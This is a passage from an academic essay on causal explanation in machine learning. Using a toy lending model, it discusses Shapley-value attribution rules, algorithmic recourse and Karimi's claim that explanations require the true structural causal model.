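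The lender's scoring rule is like the pedal relation. The best straight line for predicting repayment from savings has a slope of 1 only because income and luck contribute equally to the variation in savings. If incomes became more unequal and their variance rose from 1 to 3, the best slope would rise to 1.5. The old regularity between savings and repayment would no longer hold, but the equations S ← I + U₂ and Y ← 2I + U₃ would still be true, because only the distribution of income would have changed.

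Pearl's models use structural equations in Haavelmo's sense. *The Foundations of Causal Inference* (Pearl, 2010) presents them as a generalisation of the equations that econometricians and social scientists used in the 1950s and 1960s. Bareinboim and colleagues trace the idea of representing an intervention by changing an equation back to Haavelmo too.

In *A Case Study in Realism*, Cartwright argues that econometricians' methods commit them to causal powers, which she calls capacities. In the demand equation q = ap + u, for example, q is the quantity people buy, p is the price and u is a random shock. Economists estimate the coefficient *a* under one arrangement of the rest of the economy, then use it to predict what will happen under another. This makes sense only if *a* measures something that price contributes to demand under both arrangements.

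Cartwright contrasts this with the approach of the econometrician David Hendry, who also looks for relations that survive changes in policy. Hendry's parameters describe an economic process as a whole, without dividing the result among separate causes. She accepts that he is a realist of a kind, because he believes that objective processes generate the data, but she finds no capacities in his models.

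A structural equation can describe more than a regularity among events, as Haavelmo's reply shows. Y ← 2I + U₃ gives what repayment would be if someone set income to a given value, and it can be true in a population where no stable pattern is visible because everything else keeps changing. For the same reason, the label "positivist" fits Pearl's models badly. Two SCMs can match on every observed event and still differ in their causal relations, which would be impossible if causes were just patterns of events. Mingers and Standing's criticism applies better to researchers who fit structural equations and then read the coefficients as summaries of correlations.

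The reply doesn't resolve most of Fleetwood's doubts about stability. To estimate the 2 in the equation, the lender needs a period in which it stays at 2. Fleetwood's imaginary researcher may have found a non-autonomous relation that broke down when its surroundings changed, as Haavelmo would suspect, or the mechanism itself may have changed. She could not tell which from a good fit to either dataset. People learn, laws change, and a tendency to repay may weaken once bankruptcy becomes less shameful. Cartwright's argument doesn't rule this out. She shows that econometric methods assume lasting capacities, and concludes that "we had better hope that nature has provided" them. *Econometrics and Reality*, which defends econometrics on realist grounds, objects that her conditions for applying econometrics are so strict that she must seriously doubt its usefulness.

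A structural equation also gives very little information about how a cause works. A reader can't tell from a coefficient of 2 whether richer borrowers repay more because they have money to spare or because they fear losing their homes. Mechanism diagrams can be more informative, though adding the missing steps as variables would produce a more detailed causal graph.

The stability problem is much smaller for a trained model, whose arithmetic stays the same until someone retrains it.

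### Three ways to read an arrow

Suppose the lender's graph is correct and includes an arrow from income to repayment. Philosophers have given several accounts of what makes such an arrow correct, and these accounts bear on how much realism the thesis about explanation requires.

One answer is that an arrow in a causal model stands for a real mechanism or power. Cartwright (1994), in *Nature's capacities and their measurement*, holds that general causal claims in science ascribe capacities to make things happen, and that scientists can measure these capacities under suitable conditions. This reading is closest to Bhaskar's view. It explains why an effect found in one setting should turn up in another, since a power goes with the thing that has it. But it requires something that can have the power, and in Kaidesoja's view borrowers can have powers but income cannot.

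In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward takes the arrow to express a fact about interventions. X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables, if some possible intervention on X would change Y while the other variables are held fixed. The intervention must affect Y only through X and be unrelated to Y's other causes, but people don't have to be able to carry it out. The moon affects the tides even though nobody can move the moon, because the tides would be different if its orbit were different. Mingers and Standing list Woodward's view under "manipulation analysis", in which an agent's actions bring something about, but this makes the view sound more dependent on agents than it is.

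Critics complain that Woodward's account is circular, because an intervention is itself a kind of cause. He accepts that the account doesn't define causation in non-causal terms. It still makes causal claims testable, since we can often know that a coin toss decided who got a top-up before we know whether top-ups affect repayment.

Backup arrangements show how this reading can differ from an account based on mechanisms. Suppose a bank takes a borrower's loan payments from a salary account, and from savings only when that account is empty. This month the money comes from the salary account. Emptying that account would not have prevented the payment, because the savings would have covered it, but the salary account still produced the payment. Woodward can keep the causal arrow from the salary account to the payment, because emptying the account would make a difference if the savings were held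 at zero. A test that switched off only one part and left the rest free to respond would miss this causal link.

Huw Price thinks the direction of a causal arrow depends on an agent's perspective. Bertrand Russell had joked in 1913 that the law of causality survived, like the monarchy, only because people wrongly thought it harmless. Price's *causal republicanism* keeps causal concepts but gives up the idea that causation is independent of agents. The fundamental laws of physics seem to make little or no distinction between past and future, so he doubts that one-way causal arrows are part of the world's basic structure. In his view, we draw them because we remember the past and deliberate about the future. When we consider an action, we hold the past fixed and ask what would follow. An agent whose memory and deliberation ran the other way in time would draw the arrows in reverse.

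Price compares causation to colour, which depends on the kind of eyes we have but is not a matter of opinion, since nobody can make grass red by deciding that it is. Borrowers, lenders and regulators all deliberate in the same direction in time, so they can be right or wrong together about whether a higher income would increase repayment. A critical realist will still object that income affects repayment, and the moon affects the tides, whether or not any agents exist to take a perspective. Price can reply that we describe even a world without agents from our own point of view, but he then concedes that the direction of the causal arrow comes partly from us.

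The thesis that explanations should track causal structure needs only Woodward's reading. To track causal structure, an explanation only has to get the system's dependences right, and facts about what would happen under an intervention are dependences of this kind. They hold whether or not anyone intervenes, so they are as independent of observers as the thesis requires. Even if Price is right about where the arrows get their direction, the explanation given to a rejected applicant can still be true or false in the same way, because the applicant is the usual sort of agent.

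The full critical realist thesis, that explaining something means identifying real mechanisms, needs Cartwright's reading or something like it. That reading adds a reason to expect an explanation to hold in new conditions, whereas Woodward asks how wide a range of interventions a relation survives and leaves the answer to be found case by case. For a neural network, the stronger reading requires few further assumptions, because researchers can inspect the arithmetic that connects one layer to the next. For borrowers, anyone who treats the arrow from income to repayment as a power has to say whose power it is and how it works, and the equation Y ← 2I + U₃ doesn't specify either.

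## Should an explanation follow the causes in the world or those in the trained model?

Suppose a rejected applicant asks how much income and savings each contributed to the lender's score. A higher income leads people to save more, but the lender's model, f(S) = S, uses only savings, S. Developers of feature attribution methods have disagreed since at least 2019 about whether their numbers should reflect the causes in the world or those in the model. Most of the dispute concerns the Shapley value, which researchers can define in several ways.

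### Dividing up a score

To work out Shapley values, imagine that the players in a game join a group one at a time, and that each receives the amount by which their arrival raises the group's earnings. This amount depends on who is already there, so we average over all possible orders of arrival. If v(T) is what a group T earns without the others, player j receives

φⱼ = Σ [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] × [v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T)]

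where n is the number of players, |T| is the size of T, and the sum covers every group T that leaves out j. Shapley proved that only this division has four attractive properties. Two of them are that the shares add up to the total and that a player who never makes a difference gets nothing.

To explain a model's output, we treat the features as players and the output as the earnings. With two features the formula becomes

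φ(income) = ½[v(I) − v(∅)] + ½[v(I, S) − v(S)]

The difficulty is that a model cannot run on only some of its inputs. We need a rule for filling in the missing ones, and Shapley's theorem does not supply it. Researchers have proposed three main rules:

- *Marginal*: draw the missing features from the whole population, whatever the known features are.
- *Conditional*: draw them from people who share the known features, which gives v(T) = E[f | X_T = x_T].
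- *Causal*: use the values they would take if someone set the known features, which gives v(T) = E[f | do(X_T = x_T)].

Two models can be compared on the applicant with an income of 1 and savings of 2. The first is the lender's f = S, with income added as an input that the formula ignores. The second is g = 2I, which a lender with income records would learn because savings add nothing to the prediction once income is known. Both give this applicant 2 points, against an average of 0, so there are 2 points to divide.

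Suppose we apply each rule to g, knowing only that the applicant has savings of 2. Under the marginal rule, we draw income from the whole population, where it averages 0, so v(S) = 0. Under the conditional rule, we draw income only from people with savings of 2, whose income averages 1, so v(S) = 2. Under the causal rule, we use the income people would have if someone set their savings to 2. Income would not change, so v(S) = 0 again.

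Consider f when we know only income. Savings average 0 under the marginal rule, so v(I) = 0. The conditional rule gives v(I) = 1 because people with an income of 1 have average savings of 1. The causal rule also gives v(I) = 1 because setting someone's income to 1 would produce the same average.

| Model | Rule | v(I) | v(S) | Credit to income | Credit to savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 2I | Marginal | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
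| g = 2I | Conditional | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| g = 2I | Causal | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| f = S | Marginal | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| f = S | Conditional | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| f = S | Causal | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The marginal values suit someone debugging the model, who wants to know how the output changes when one input changes while the other stays fixed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends them for that purpose, and recommends the conditional values for measuring how much a feature helps to predict the output in the existing population. The causal values suit someone planning a change in the world, who wants to know how the score would change if an applicant's income rose and their savings rose as a result.

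Even the causal values describe effects on the score. Computing them means tracing how income affects savings in the world and then putting the results into the lender's formula. For f, the causal value of savings is 1.5 points, although savings have no effect on what anyone repays.

### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for marginal values in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They consider a model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ whose two features are each 0 or 1 and always equal. When both are 1, the output is half a point above average, and the conditional rule gives each feature a quarter of a point, although the formula never uses the second. Janzing and colleagues regard this as a plain error. They distinguish a feature of a person from the number that someone enters into the algorithm. Changing one entry does not change the others,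 even if the features affect one another in the world, so intervening on the algorithm's inputs leads to the marginal rule. The original justification for SHAP used the conditional rule, with the marginal rule as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal rule was the correct one and that others should stop trying to improve on it.

The usual objection is that the marginal rule tests the model on impossible cases. In this example it sets x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, which never happens. A second model, f(x₁, x₂) = x₂, gives the same output as the first in every case that occurs, yet the marginal rule gives all the credit to x₁ in the first model and to x₂ in the second. The conditional rule gives the two features equal credit in both models. The difference between the formulas matters to a programmer who has to repair the code, but not to someone who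 will only ever see the outputs for actual people.

An explanation can be easy to read even when it relies on impossible cases. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity ratings to a variant that draws each missing feature separately, which produces even more unrealistic combinations. These ratings measure how easily people follow an explanation, but they are weak evidence of whether it is correct.

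In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argued that each rule is right for some purposes. In their first example, a bank explains a loan decision. They trained a model to predict defaults on the peer-to-peer lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and then set up to ten of the features, one after another, to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

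Their second example used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia. They simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, and fitted a Lasso, a linear model that drops most of its inputs. This time the conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes. A Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, so it may drop a real cause. The marginal rule gives a dropped gene no credit, whereas the conditional rule gives it some if it is correlated with a gene the model kept.

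The loan experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because Chen and colleagues judged success by the model's own prediction. A ranking derived from the formula should be good at changing the formula's output, and the experiment does not test whether anyone would become more likely to repay. The gene experiment compares the rankings with simulated causes, but it supports the conditional rule only as a way of choosing which genes to test next, since the rule also gives credit to harmless genes that are correlated with the causes.

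"True to the data" therefore does not mean true to the causes in the world. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) compared four causal arrangements of two features that all produce the same distribution of data, and the conditional values were the same for all four. That is why the conditional rule in the table gives savings a point under g, although saving more would change neither the applicant's income nor the score.

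Heskes and colleagues also object to the marginal rule. Suppose a model predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature, and it is 13 degrees on one autumn day and one winter day. Marginal values give the same explanation for both days, even though 13 degrees is mild for winter and cool for autumn. Causal values also give credit to the season, because it affects the temperature.

This leaves a choice about how to share credit along a causal chain. The causal values for f above split income's effect through savings evenly between the two features. An asymmetric version, which always introduces causes before their effects, gives all of that effect to income, so each feature receives 1 point. Heskes and colleagues think either version may be preferable depending on the context, but they note a drawback of the asymmetric one, whose values can jump when someone adds an arrow with no strength to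 the graph.

Observational values can suggest an effect where there is none. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine patients who eat breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. The reading is G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise, where C is the carbohydrate eaten and Y is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise. The noise has a standard deviation of 10, and 15% of patients have diabetes. Suppose the reading is 129. If the patient ate the average amount, 60, this is halfway between the readings we would expect with and without diabetes, so the probability of diabetes stays at 15%. If the patient ate 100, we would expect a reading of 125 without diabetes and 165 with it, so the probability falls below 0.1%. Carbohydrates therefore count as evidence against diabetes in an ordinary Shapley value, and a careless reader might conclude that a large breakfast protects people from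 the disease.

Martin and Haufe's remedy is to intervene on the other features instead of observing them. If someone sets the glucose reading from outside, it no longer carries information about the patient, and the credit for carbohydrates drops to zero. This requires knowing that breakfast and diabetes both affect glucose, which the data alone cannot establish. The remedy also leaves other kinds of association in place. If we use it to measure how relevant our applicant's income and savings are to repayment, it gives income 2 and savings 1. Savings still receive credit because they are correlated with repayment on their own.

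Researchers have still not settled on one rule, and two publications from February 2026 disagree about which is normal. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), the marginal rule has become dominant in recent research and in the most popular software, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional rule as standard. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) gives a further reason for caution about conditional values. For the model x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ with correlated inputs, the conditional values contain the squares of x₁ and x₂, which do not appear in the formula. The paper describes an alternative that adjusts for the correlation but stays closer to the formula.

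The conditional rule remains useful for finding proxies. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. When they added body mass index to the list of features to explain, the conditional rule gave it credit even though the model did not use it. This is misleading as a description of the formula, but it could help a regulator who suspects that a lender has removed a sensitive feature and still relies on it through other features. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) also accepts the marginal rule for questions about intervening on a model and prefers the conditional rule for finding which features carry information.

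Chen and colleagues were right that the choice depends on the purpose, but their two options leave out the purpose that matters most to many applicants, which is to change a rejection. Karimi, who sorts questions about AI by their target, gives "How can I change my loan rejection?" as an example of a question about a decision. To answer it, we need to know what the formula does with each feature and what the applicant can do to change those features.

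### Advice that people act on

*Algorithmic recourse* is advice on how to get a decision changed. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) object in *Algorithmic Recourse* that a counterfactual explanation such as "With savings of 3 you would have been accepted" describes the situation a person would need to be in, but not how to get there. They propose looking for the smallest intervention that would change the decision.

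Suppose another lender adds income and savings and requires a total of 5. Our applicant has 3. The nearest passing combination is an income of 2 and savings of 3, which looks like two separate tasks. In the lender's world, though, raising income by 1 also raises savings by 1, so a better-paid job would be enough.

Such advice requires knowing how this particular person's savings would respond to a rise in income. The survey *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a proof that nobody can guarantee successful recourse without the full causal model. A later method needs only the causal graph, but its recourse succeeds with high probability rather than with certainty.

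An applicant can follow correct advice and raise the score without becoming more likely to repay, for example by topping up an account with a relative's money. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) calls this kind of response to a model *gaming*. Distinguishing gaming from improvement requires the causal graph of the world. Even a fully accurate description of f is not enough, because repayment does not appear in the formula.

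König and colleagues would recommend only actions that lead to real improvement, and would use causal knowledge to design a decision system that stays accurate after people follow the advice. In our example, the lender could start recording income and switch to g = 2I. The only way to raise the score would then be to raise income, which also raises repayment.

The lender also has reason to avoid rewarding gaming, because gaming can make savings a worse predictor of repayment. Suppose borrowed top-ups add variation with a variance of 2 to savings, and this variation is unrelated to anything else about the applicants. The variance of savings doubles from 2 to 4, while their covariance with repayment stays at 2. When the lender retrains its model, the slope falls from 1 to 0.5 and the average squared error rises from 3 to 4. Someone with one unit more in savings than average now scores 0.5 instead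 of 1, even if they borrowed nothing.

Avasarala and colleagues model this feedback between advice, behaviour and retraining. In their experiments on real and partly simulated credit data, models that allowed for people's causal responses gave them less incentive to manipulate features that do not affect repayment. But the lender must solve a harder optimisation problem, which can have several local solutions even when ordinary training has only one.

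An applicant may still want an explanation that follows the formula. Someone who suspects that the lender misread a bank statement, or who objects to counting savings at all, needs to know what f does. But when the lender recommends an action, it should also know how that action would affect repayment.

### Learning about the world from a model

A scientist who trains a model on medical records usually cares more about the patients than about the model. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) argues that *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, limits our understanding of a phenomenon such as disease more than our failure to understand the network does.

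Her first example is Thomas Schelling's simulation of segregation. Two types of people occupy a grid, and anyone with fewer than 30% of their neighbours of the same type moves to an empty square. The board ends up segregated, which shows how fairly mild preferences could produce segregation. Whether the simulation explains segregation in an actual city depends on evidence that people there move for this reason, and not on whether it is run on a computer or with coins on a chequerboard.

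Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One identifies melanoma from photographs of skin. Doctors already have extensive evidence connecting the appearance of moles with cancer, so she thinks they can learn from the network why a particular mole deserves a biopsy. The second, called "deep patient", uses medical records to predict 78 conditions. It did surprisingly badly on diabetes without complications. Its developers suspected that this was because screening for diabetes is so routine that having had the test reveals little about a patient, which suggests that the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests. Sullivan finds the link between network and phenomenon weakest in the third, which guesses sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Its developers took its accuracy as support for a theory about hormones before birth, although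 it had also picked up on grooming and photographic conventions.

These cases are a good argument that the link matters, but they do not show that opacity is harmless, since none of the three networks is transparent. Critics have also questioned whether the two problems are separate. To find out whether deep patient tracks disease or doctors' habits, someone has to learn something about the network, namely which features it uses. The comparison with Schelling is also imperfect, because his rule fits in a sentence and nobody has a comparably short description of what a network trained on medical records computes.

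Beisbart argues in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* that a prediction explains an event only if the reasoning behind it contains an explanation, such as a law or a description of causes. A conventional weather simulation meets this condition because its programmers put the equations of fluid motion into it. A network trained on past weather may predict nearly as well, but at first all we can say about its reasoning is that the weather behaves as the network's function describes. That function may contain a law of nature, but scientists typically don't know whether it does, so they aren't justified in accepting the explanation even if it is there.

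*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) discusses how to analyse models to learn about real-world phenomena. A model that minimises squared error approximates the average outcome among people with given features, so a correct description of a good model also approximately describes that average. The lender can therefore learn about real borrowers from f, but only about associations unless it makes further causal assumptions.

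In *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, Buijsman looks for causal explanations in models that researchers build for causal inference. He adopts an account like Woodward's, on which we explain something by giving its causes and saying what would have happened had they been different. To give such an explanation, researchers first need a causal graph and then estimates of how strong each causal link in it is. Machine learning can help them find both.

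Learning the graph is the less reliable part. In one method, many networks generate imitations of the data, each using a different candidate graph, and another network classifies data as real or imitation. The method selects the graph that produced the most convincing imitation. In tests Buijsman reports, it found one true arrow in 54 of 100 runs and reversed it in 35. It included a different, incorrect arrow in 95 runs.

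Estimating strengths works better if the graph is right. A technique called double machine learning, which Buijsman illustrates with the equations

y = θT + g(X) + E₁ and T = m(X) + E₂,

estimates the effect θ of a treatment T on an outcome y when other factors X affect both. To measure the effect of savings on repayment, the lender would train one model to predict savings from income and another to predict repayment from income. It would then check whether the errors of the first model predict those of the second. Here the errors are just the background terms U₂ and U₃, which are unrelated, so the estimated effect is correctly 0. The same procedure would also give 0 if savings raised income and thereby repayment, so the lender has to know which way the arrow runs before it can interpret the estimate.

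Buijsman's example from practice is a study of chemical dispersants for oil spills. The researchers started with a causal graph and used double machine learning to estimate the strength of its arrows. They found that dispersants increase the number and productivity of cells, which break down the oil faster. The effect depends on salinity, and adding dispersant slowed the breakdown in less salty water. This looks like a causal explanation, and machine learning contributed to it.

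Beisbart would say that people still have to identify the variables as causes. He makes a similar point about a network that recovered Newton's law of gravitation from planetary orbits. Its designers had built in Newton's second and third laws, so he calls the result "explanation in, explanation out". That phrase slightly understates what the oil study achieved, because the graph did not contain the estimates. But both cases support a limited version of Buijsman's claim, that machine learning can extend a causal explanation when scientists start with good causal assumptions.

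### Why training produced this model

So far the world's causes and the model's workings have answered different questions. A critical realist can accept this and still argue that the world belongs in an explanation of the model itself, because nobody chose the slope of 1 in the lender's formula. Training produced it, and the structure of the world determined what training would find. For a model that predicts repayment from savings, the best slope is

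w = 2 Var(I) / [Var(I) + Var(U₂)]

With both variances equal to 1, the slope is 1. If income had not affected savings, the slope would have been 0. The mechanisms that govern borrowers are therefore among the causes of the model, even if nobody at the lender ever thought about them.

Buijsman discusses a hospital model that shows why this can matter. The model predicted the risk of death for patients with pneumonia, and gave a lower risk to those who also had asthma. An accurate account of its formula would show that asthma lowers the predicted risk, but not that the hospital sent patients with both conditions straight to intensive care, where they received more treatment. This practice explains what the model learned, and is a reason not to use the model to decide who needs intensive care, since patients with asthma might then lose the treatment that had kept their risk low.

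Buijsman calls the extra care a confounder, meaning a common cause of asthma and survival. It seems more accurate to call it a step between them, because asthma led to the extra care. In that case, the model may have been right about how patients with asthma fared under the hospital's existing policy. Its mistake would appear only when someone used the model to change that policy.

The realist therefore also explains why the model has its dependences and which changes in the world would make them unreliable. For the lender, a government payment to everyone with a low income would be such a change, because it would weaken the connection between income and savings. One could not learn this from the formula f(S) = S.

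The argument does not help explain how the finished model turns an input into an output. Once training has ended, f gives 2 for savings of 2 whatever happens to incomes. Buijsman hesitates to call even the inputs causes of the output, because philosophers usually classify software as abstract and only a physical machine running it has causes in the ordinary sense. But he accepts that the output depends counterfactually on the inputs, and an explanation that describes this dependence correctly follows the model's own structure.

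The world is also only one influence on what a model learns. In their gene experiment, Chen and colleagues also fitted an Elastic Net, a linear model that tends to share weight among correlated inputs where a Lasso would pick one of them. The genes and the simulated causes were the same, but the two methods produced different models. The lender's model relies on savings partly because of how borrowers behave and partly because the lender kept no records of income. An explanation of why training produced a particular model has to include these choices. We also can't identify the world's contribution from the model alone, since the lender's model would have learned the same slope if savings did cause repayment.

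## Does explaining a learned system require the true causal model?

The lender can truthfully tell a rejected applicant that savings of 3 would have led to approval, even if it doesn't know why people save or repay. Researchers disagree about how much more an explanation needs. Some require only a true belief about a cause of the decision, while Karimi requires the complete causal model that governs the system.

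### True beliefs about causes

Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, starts from a condition most philosophers accept, that people understand why something happened only if they have a true belief about what caused it. An explanation can be satisfying because it is familiar and still be wrong about the cause, so Baron wants guarantees for methods of explanation. Under *basic causal certification*, everything a method presents as a cause is one. Under *complete causal certification*, the method also leaves no cause out. Both concern the causes of the trained model's output, not the causes at work among borrowers.

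Baron uses Woodward's definition, under which an input is a cause if some possible value of it would change the decision while the other inputs stay fixed. In Baron's example, a bank refuses a loan to Sara, who is 25 and has an income of 60,000 and savings of 20,000. The bank reports that she would have got the loan with 4,000 more in income, with 4,000 more in savings, or if she had been six years younger. Each change involves only one input and reverses the decision, so all three inputs are causes.

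Counterfactual explanations pass the basic test but fail the complete one. Developers usually look for the smallest changes that would reverse a decision, so an input that matters only at more extreme values may never appear. Baron imagines a bank that measures the size of changes so that a change of race always counts as larger than a change in income, savings or debt. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination would then get a list of true counterfactuals that never includes race, even if changing race alone would have reversed the decision.

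Some inputs matter only in combination, and Baron calls these parts of a cause. His definition is too broad because it can also include inputs that the model ignores. If the lender adds income to the inputs of f(S) = S but the formula ignores it, changing savings and income together still changes the score, so income would count as part of a cause. We can fix this by requiring that no smaller group of changes would have the same effect.

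Baron recommends giving people two lists: a complete list of a decision's causes, so they can contest it, and a list of feasible changes that could get them a better one. He leaves open whether anyone could compute the first list for a large model. His argument is a good reason to demand that explanations be true about what causes the model's decisions. It doesn't require a causal model of borrowers, and it allows for partial understanding, since someone who correctly identifies one cause already understands something.

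### Explanations that guide action

In *Causal Explanations and XAI*, Beckers (2022) accepts that one can explain a model's own behaviour without a causal model of the world, but argues that explanations meant to guide action require one. In his example, a bank approves a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. Savings equal 30% of income plus an initial deposit, and everyone with savings above 1,000,000 rents a safe deposit box. Every applicant with a box gets a loan, so a method that searches for conditions guaranteeing approval might return the box as an explanation. But renting a box would not help an applicant get a loan, because it does not change their income or savings.

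An applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 would need an income of just over 100,000 if savings stayed the same. But savings rise with income, so just over 85,000 is enough. The lower figure could still mislead an applicant who gets the raise and then spends the savings. Beckers therefore includes three things in a counterfactual explanation: the change, the values that stay fixed, and the variables that nobody should interfere with. Here, income rises to just over 85,000, the initial deposit stays at 2,500, and savings continue to follow income.

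Beckers proves that several of these distinctions no longer apply if no input affects another. Much work on explanations for action makes that assumption, although it is rarely true.

Beckers also gives a case in which a complete record of inputs and outputs would miss a cause. Billy rejects every religious job candidate, Cindy rejects every candidate who isn't religious, and a candidate needs the approval of both. Nobody is hired, so changing a candidate's religion never changes the outcome. Yet Billy rejects religious candidates because of their religion. Beckers's definition of an *actual cause* identifies religion as a cause by tracing its effect through Billy's decision. The example supports requiring a causal model of the hiring process, but not one of the candidates' lives.

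Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, show why nobody can in general guarantee successful recourse without the full causal model if the recommended action affects other features. More data, even from randomised experiments, do not help, because two structural causal models can give the same predictions for every observation and experiment but different counterfactual outcomes for the same individual.

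We can build such a pair from the lender's world, where S ← I + U₂. Suppose a second world follows the same equation for incomes below 1.5, but S ← I − U₂ above that level. People who would save more than usual on a modest income would then save less than usual on a high one. Since U₂ is equally likely to be positive or negative, savings at each income have the same distribution in both worlds, and an experiment that assigned incomes at random would give the same results. Our applicant has an income of 1 and savings of 2, so U₂ = 1. If the applicant's income had been 2, savings would have been 3 in the first world, enough for approval, but only 1 in the second.

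Following people through a pay rise would distinguish the two worlds only if their luck stayed the same, which is a further assumption.

Karimi and colleagues propose that a lender with only the causal graph and data average over people similar to the applicant. In both worlds, about 16% of people with an income of 2 have savings of at least 3. To offer a 95% chance of approval, the lender would have to recommend an income of about 4.65. Our applicant may be approved with a much lower income, but the lender can't guarantee it.

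### Karimi's two theorems

Karimi makes the most general claim, that accurate and complete explanations of AI require the true structural causal model. He divides requests for explanation into six questions and assigns them to the three levels of Pearl's ladder of causation.

| Target | Questions | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Data | What explains the distribution of the data? What underlying factors generate them? | Association |
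| Model | How does the model turn inputs into outputs? How do its internal mechanisms work? | Intervention |
| Decision | Why did the model make this decision? Why would it differ if the input had been different? | Counterfactual |

An answer is accurate and complete, in Karimi's sense, if it exactly reproduces the result that the true SCM gives at the relevant level.

Karimi's first theorem is that the true SCM is *sufficient*. Anyone with full access to it can answer all six questions, provided that there are no causal loops or unmeasured common causes and the background factors are well defined. He proves this one question at a time. The equations and the distribution of the background factors together determine the distribution of the data. Following the equations from the inputs through the hidden layers shows how the model works. Abduction, action and prediction give the counterfactuals.

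This follows almost immediately from the definition, because the true SCM agrees with itself. The theorem also requires an SCM that includes both the trained model and the world. The lender's three equations for income, savings and repayment don't describe how the model calculates scores, so we would have to add a fourth, F ← S, for the score F.

Even the true SCM may give only probabilities about an individual. If the lender recorded only whether savings were above average, many values of U₂ would fit the same applicant, and they would give different answers about what a pay rise would have done. Someone can also have the right equations without understanding them. Karimi accepts that a perfect causal model of an image's pixels would be unhelpful until someone translated it into concepts that people use.

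The second theorem is that the true SCM is *necessary*. If an unknown SCM, M, generated the data, and a rival, M̂, differs from M in at least one structural equation or in the distribution of background factors, then M̂ gives a wrong or incomplete answer to at least one of the six questions.

Karimi argues by contradiction. Suppose M̂ answered everything correctly. If its equations differ, it may imply a different distribution of data. If it fits the data, it can still predict different results for interventions. If it gets those right too, it may give different counterfactuals. But the proof needs one of these differences to occur, and showing that each is possible does not establish that. Karimi fills the gap by assuming that the six questions form a *separating family* for the class of models under consideration:

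if M ≠ M̂, then Q(M) ≠ Q(M̂) for at least one question Q.

Given this assumption, the theorem follows in one step. The rival differs from the true model, so it answers some question differently, and by definition an answer that differs from the true model's is not accurate and complete. Nearly all the content of the theorem therefore comes from the definition and the assumption.

### Two models with the same answers

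The assumption is false if we allow all SCMs. Consider two models of how X affects Y:

- Y ← X + U
- Y ← X − U

In both models, U is independent of X and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The equations are different, but −U has the same distribution as U, so both models imply the same data and the same results for every intervention. They also imply the same counterfactuals for individuals, and differ only in the sign of U. For a person with X = 1 and Y = 1.5, U must be 0.5 in the first model and −0.5 in the second, but in both models Y would have been 2.5 if X had been 2.

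Chen and Du (2025) prove in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* that two SCMs give the same answer to every question at every level of the ladder if they differ only by a one-to-one relabelling of each background factor. The relabelling must turn the distribution of the factors in one model into their distribution in the other, and the equations must then give the same results. The example is an instance of this result in which the relabelling replaces U with −U.

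The background factors may even differ in number. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) describes two models of a variable that cannot be distinguished by any question about the variable itself. In one, the variable equals a single normal factor with variance 2, and in the other, it is the sum of two independent normal factors with variance 1 each.

A relabelling has to be the same in all circumstances. In the second savings world above, the sign of U₂ changes only for people with higher incomes, which does alter what would have happened to our applicant. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) gives an example from robotics. If we ask what would have happened had a robot acted differently, the hidden shove or friction that affected it must stay the same. We may describe the shove in different coordinates, but we can't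 replace it with a different shove just because the action has changed.

Karimi could reply that the question about underlying factors separates the two models, since they assign the person different values of U. But then the question would simply ask for the SCM, and it would be trivial that only the SCM answers it. The reply also conflicts with Karimi's appendix, where both questions about data have the same answer whenever two models imply the same distribution. Karimi then argues that Markov-equivalent models can still be separated because at least one of their arrows points in a different direction, but the two models here have the same arrow from X to Y.

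One could repair the theorem by restricting the class of models, for instance by requiring every background factor to have a standard normal distribution and enter its equation with a plus sign. Chen and Du show that, under some technical conditions, observational data determine every counterfactual if we know the causal order, the background factors are independent, and each variable either always rises or always falls with its own background factor. This restriction would rule out the second savings world, where savings rise with U₂ at low incomes and fall with it at high ones. But X + U and X − U both satisfy the restriction, so it still doesn't make the separating assumption true.

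The other repair is to count two SCMs as the same if they imply the same answers to all causal questions. The theorem would then be that a model not causally equivalent to the true one implies a wrong answer to some causal question. This is true by the definition of "causally equivalent", as long as the six questions cover the whole ladder.

Even the repaired theorem concerns the six questions taken together, so a rival SCM must give a wrong answer to at least one but could give correct answers to the other five. Suppose the lender wrongly believes that repayment follows Y ← 3I + U₃. It will misjudge how a pay rise affects repayment, but it can still correctly predict how a pay rise affects savings and the score, because that calculation doesn't use the wrong equation. Someone who wants to explain only the effects on savings and the score doesn't need the true equation for repayment.

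### Questions about the model itself

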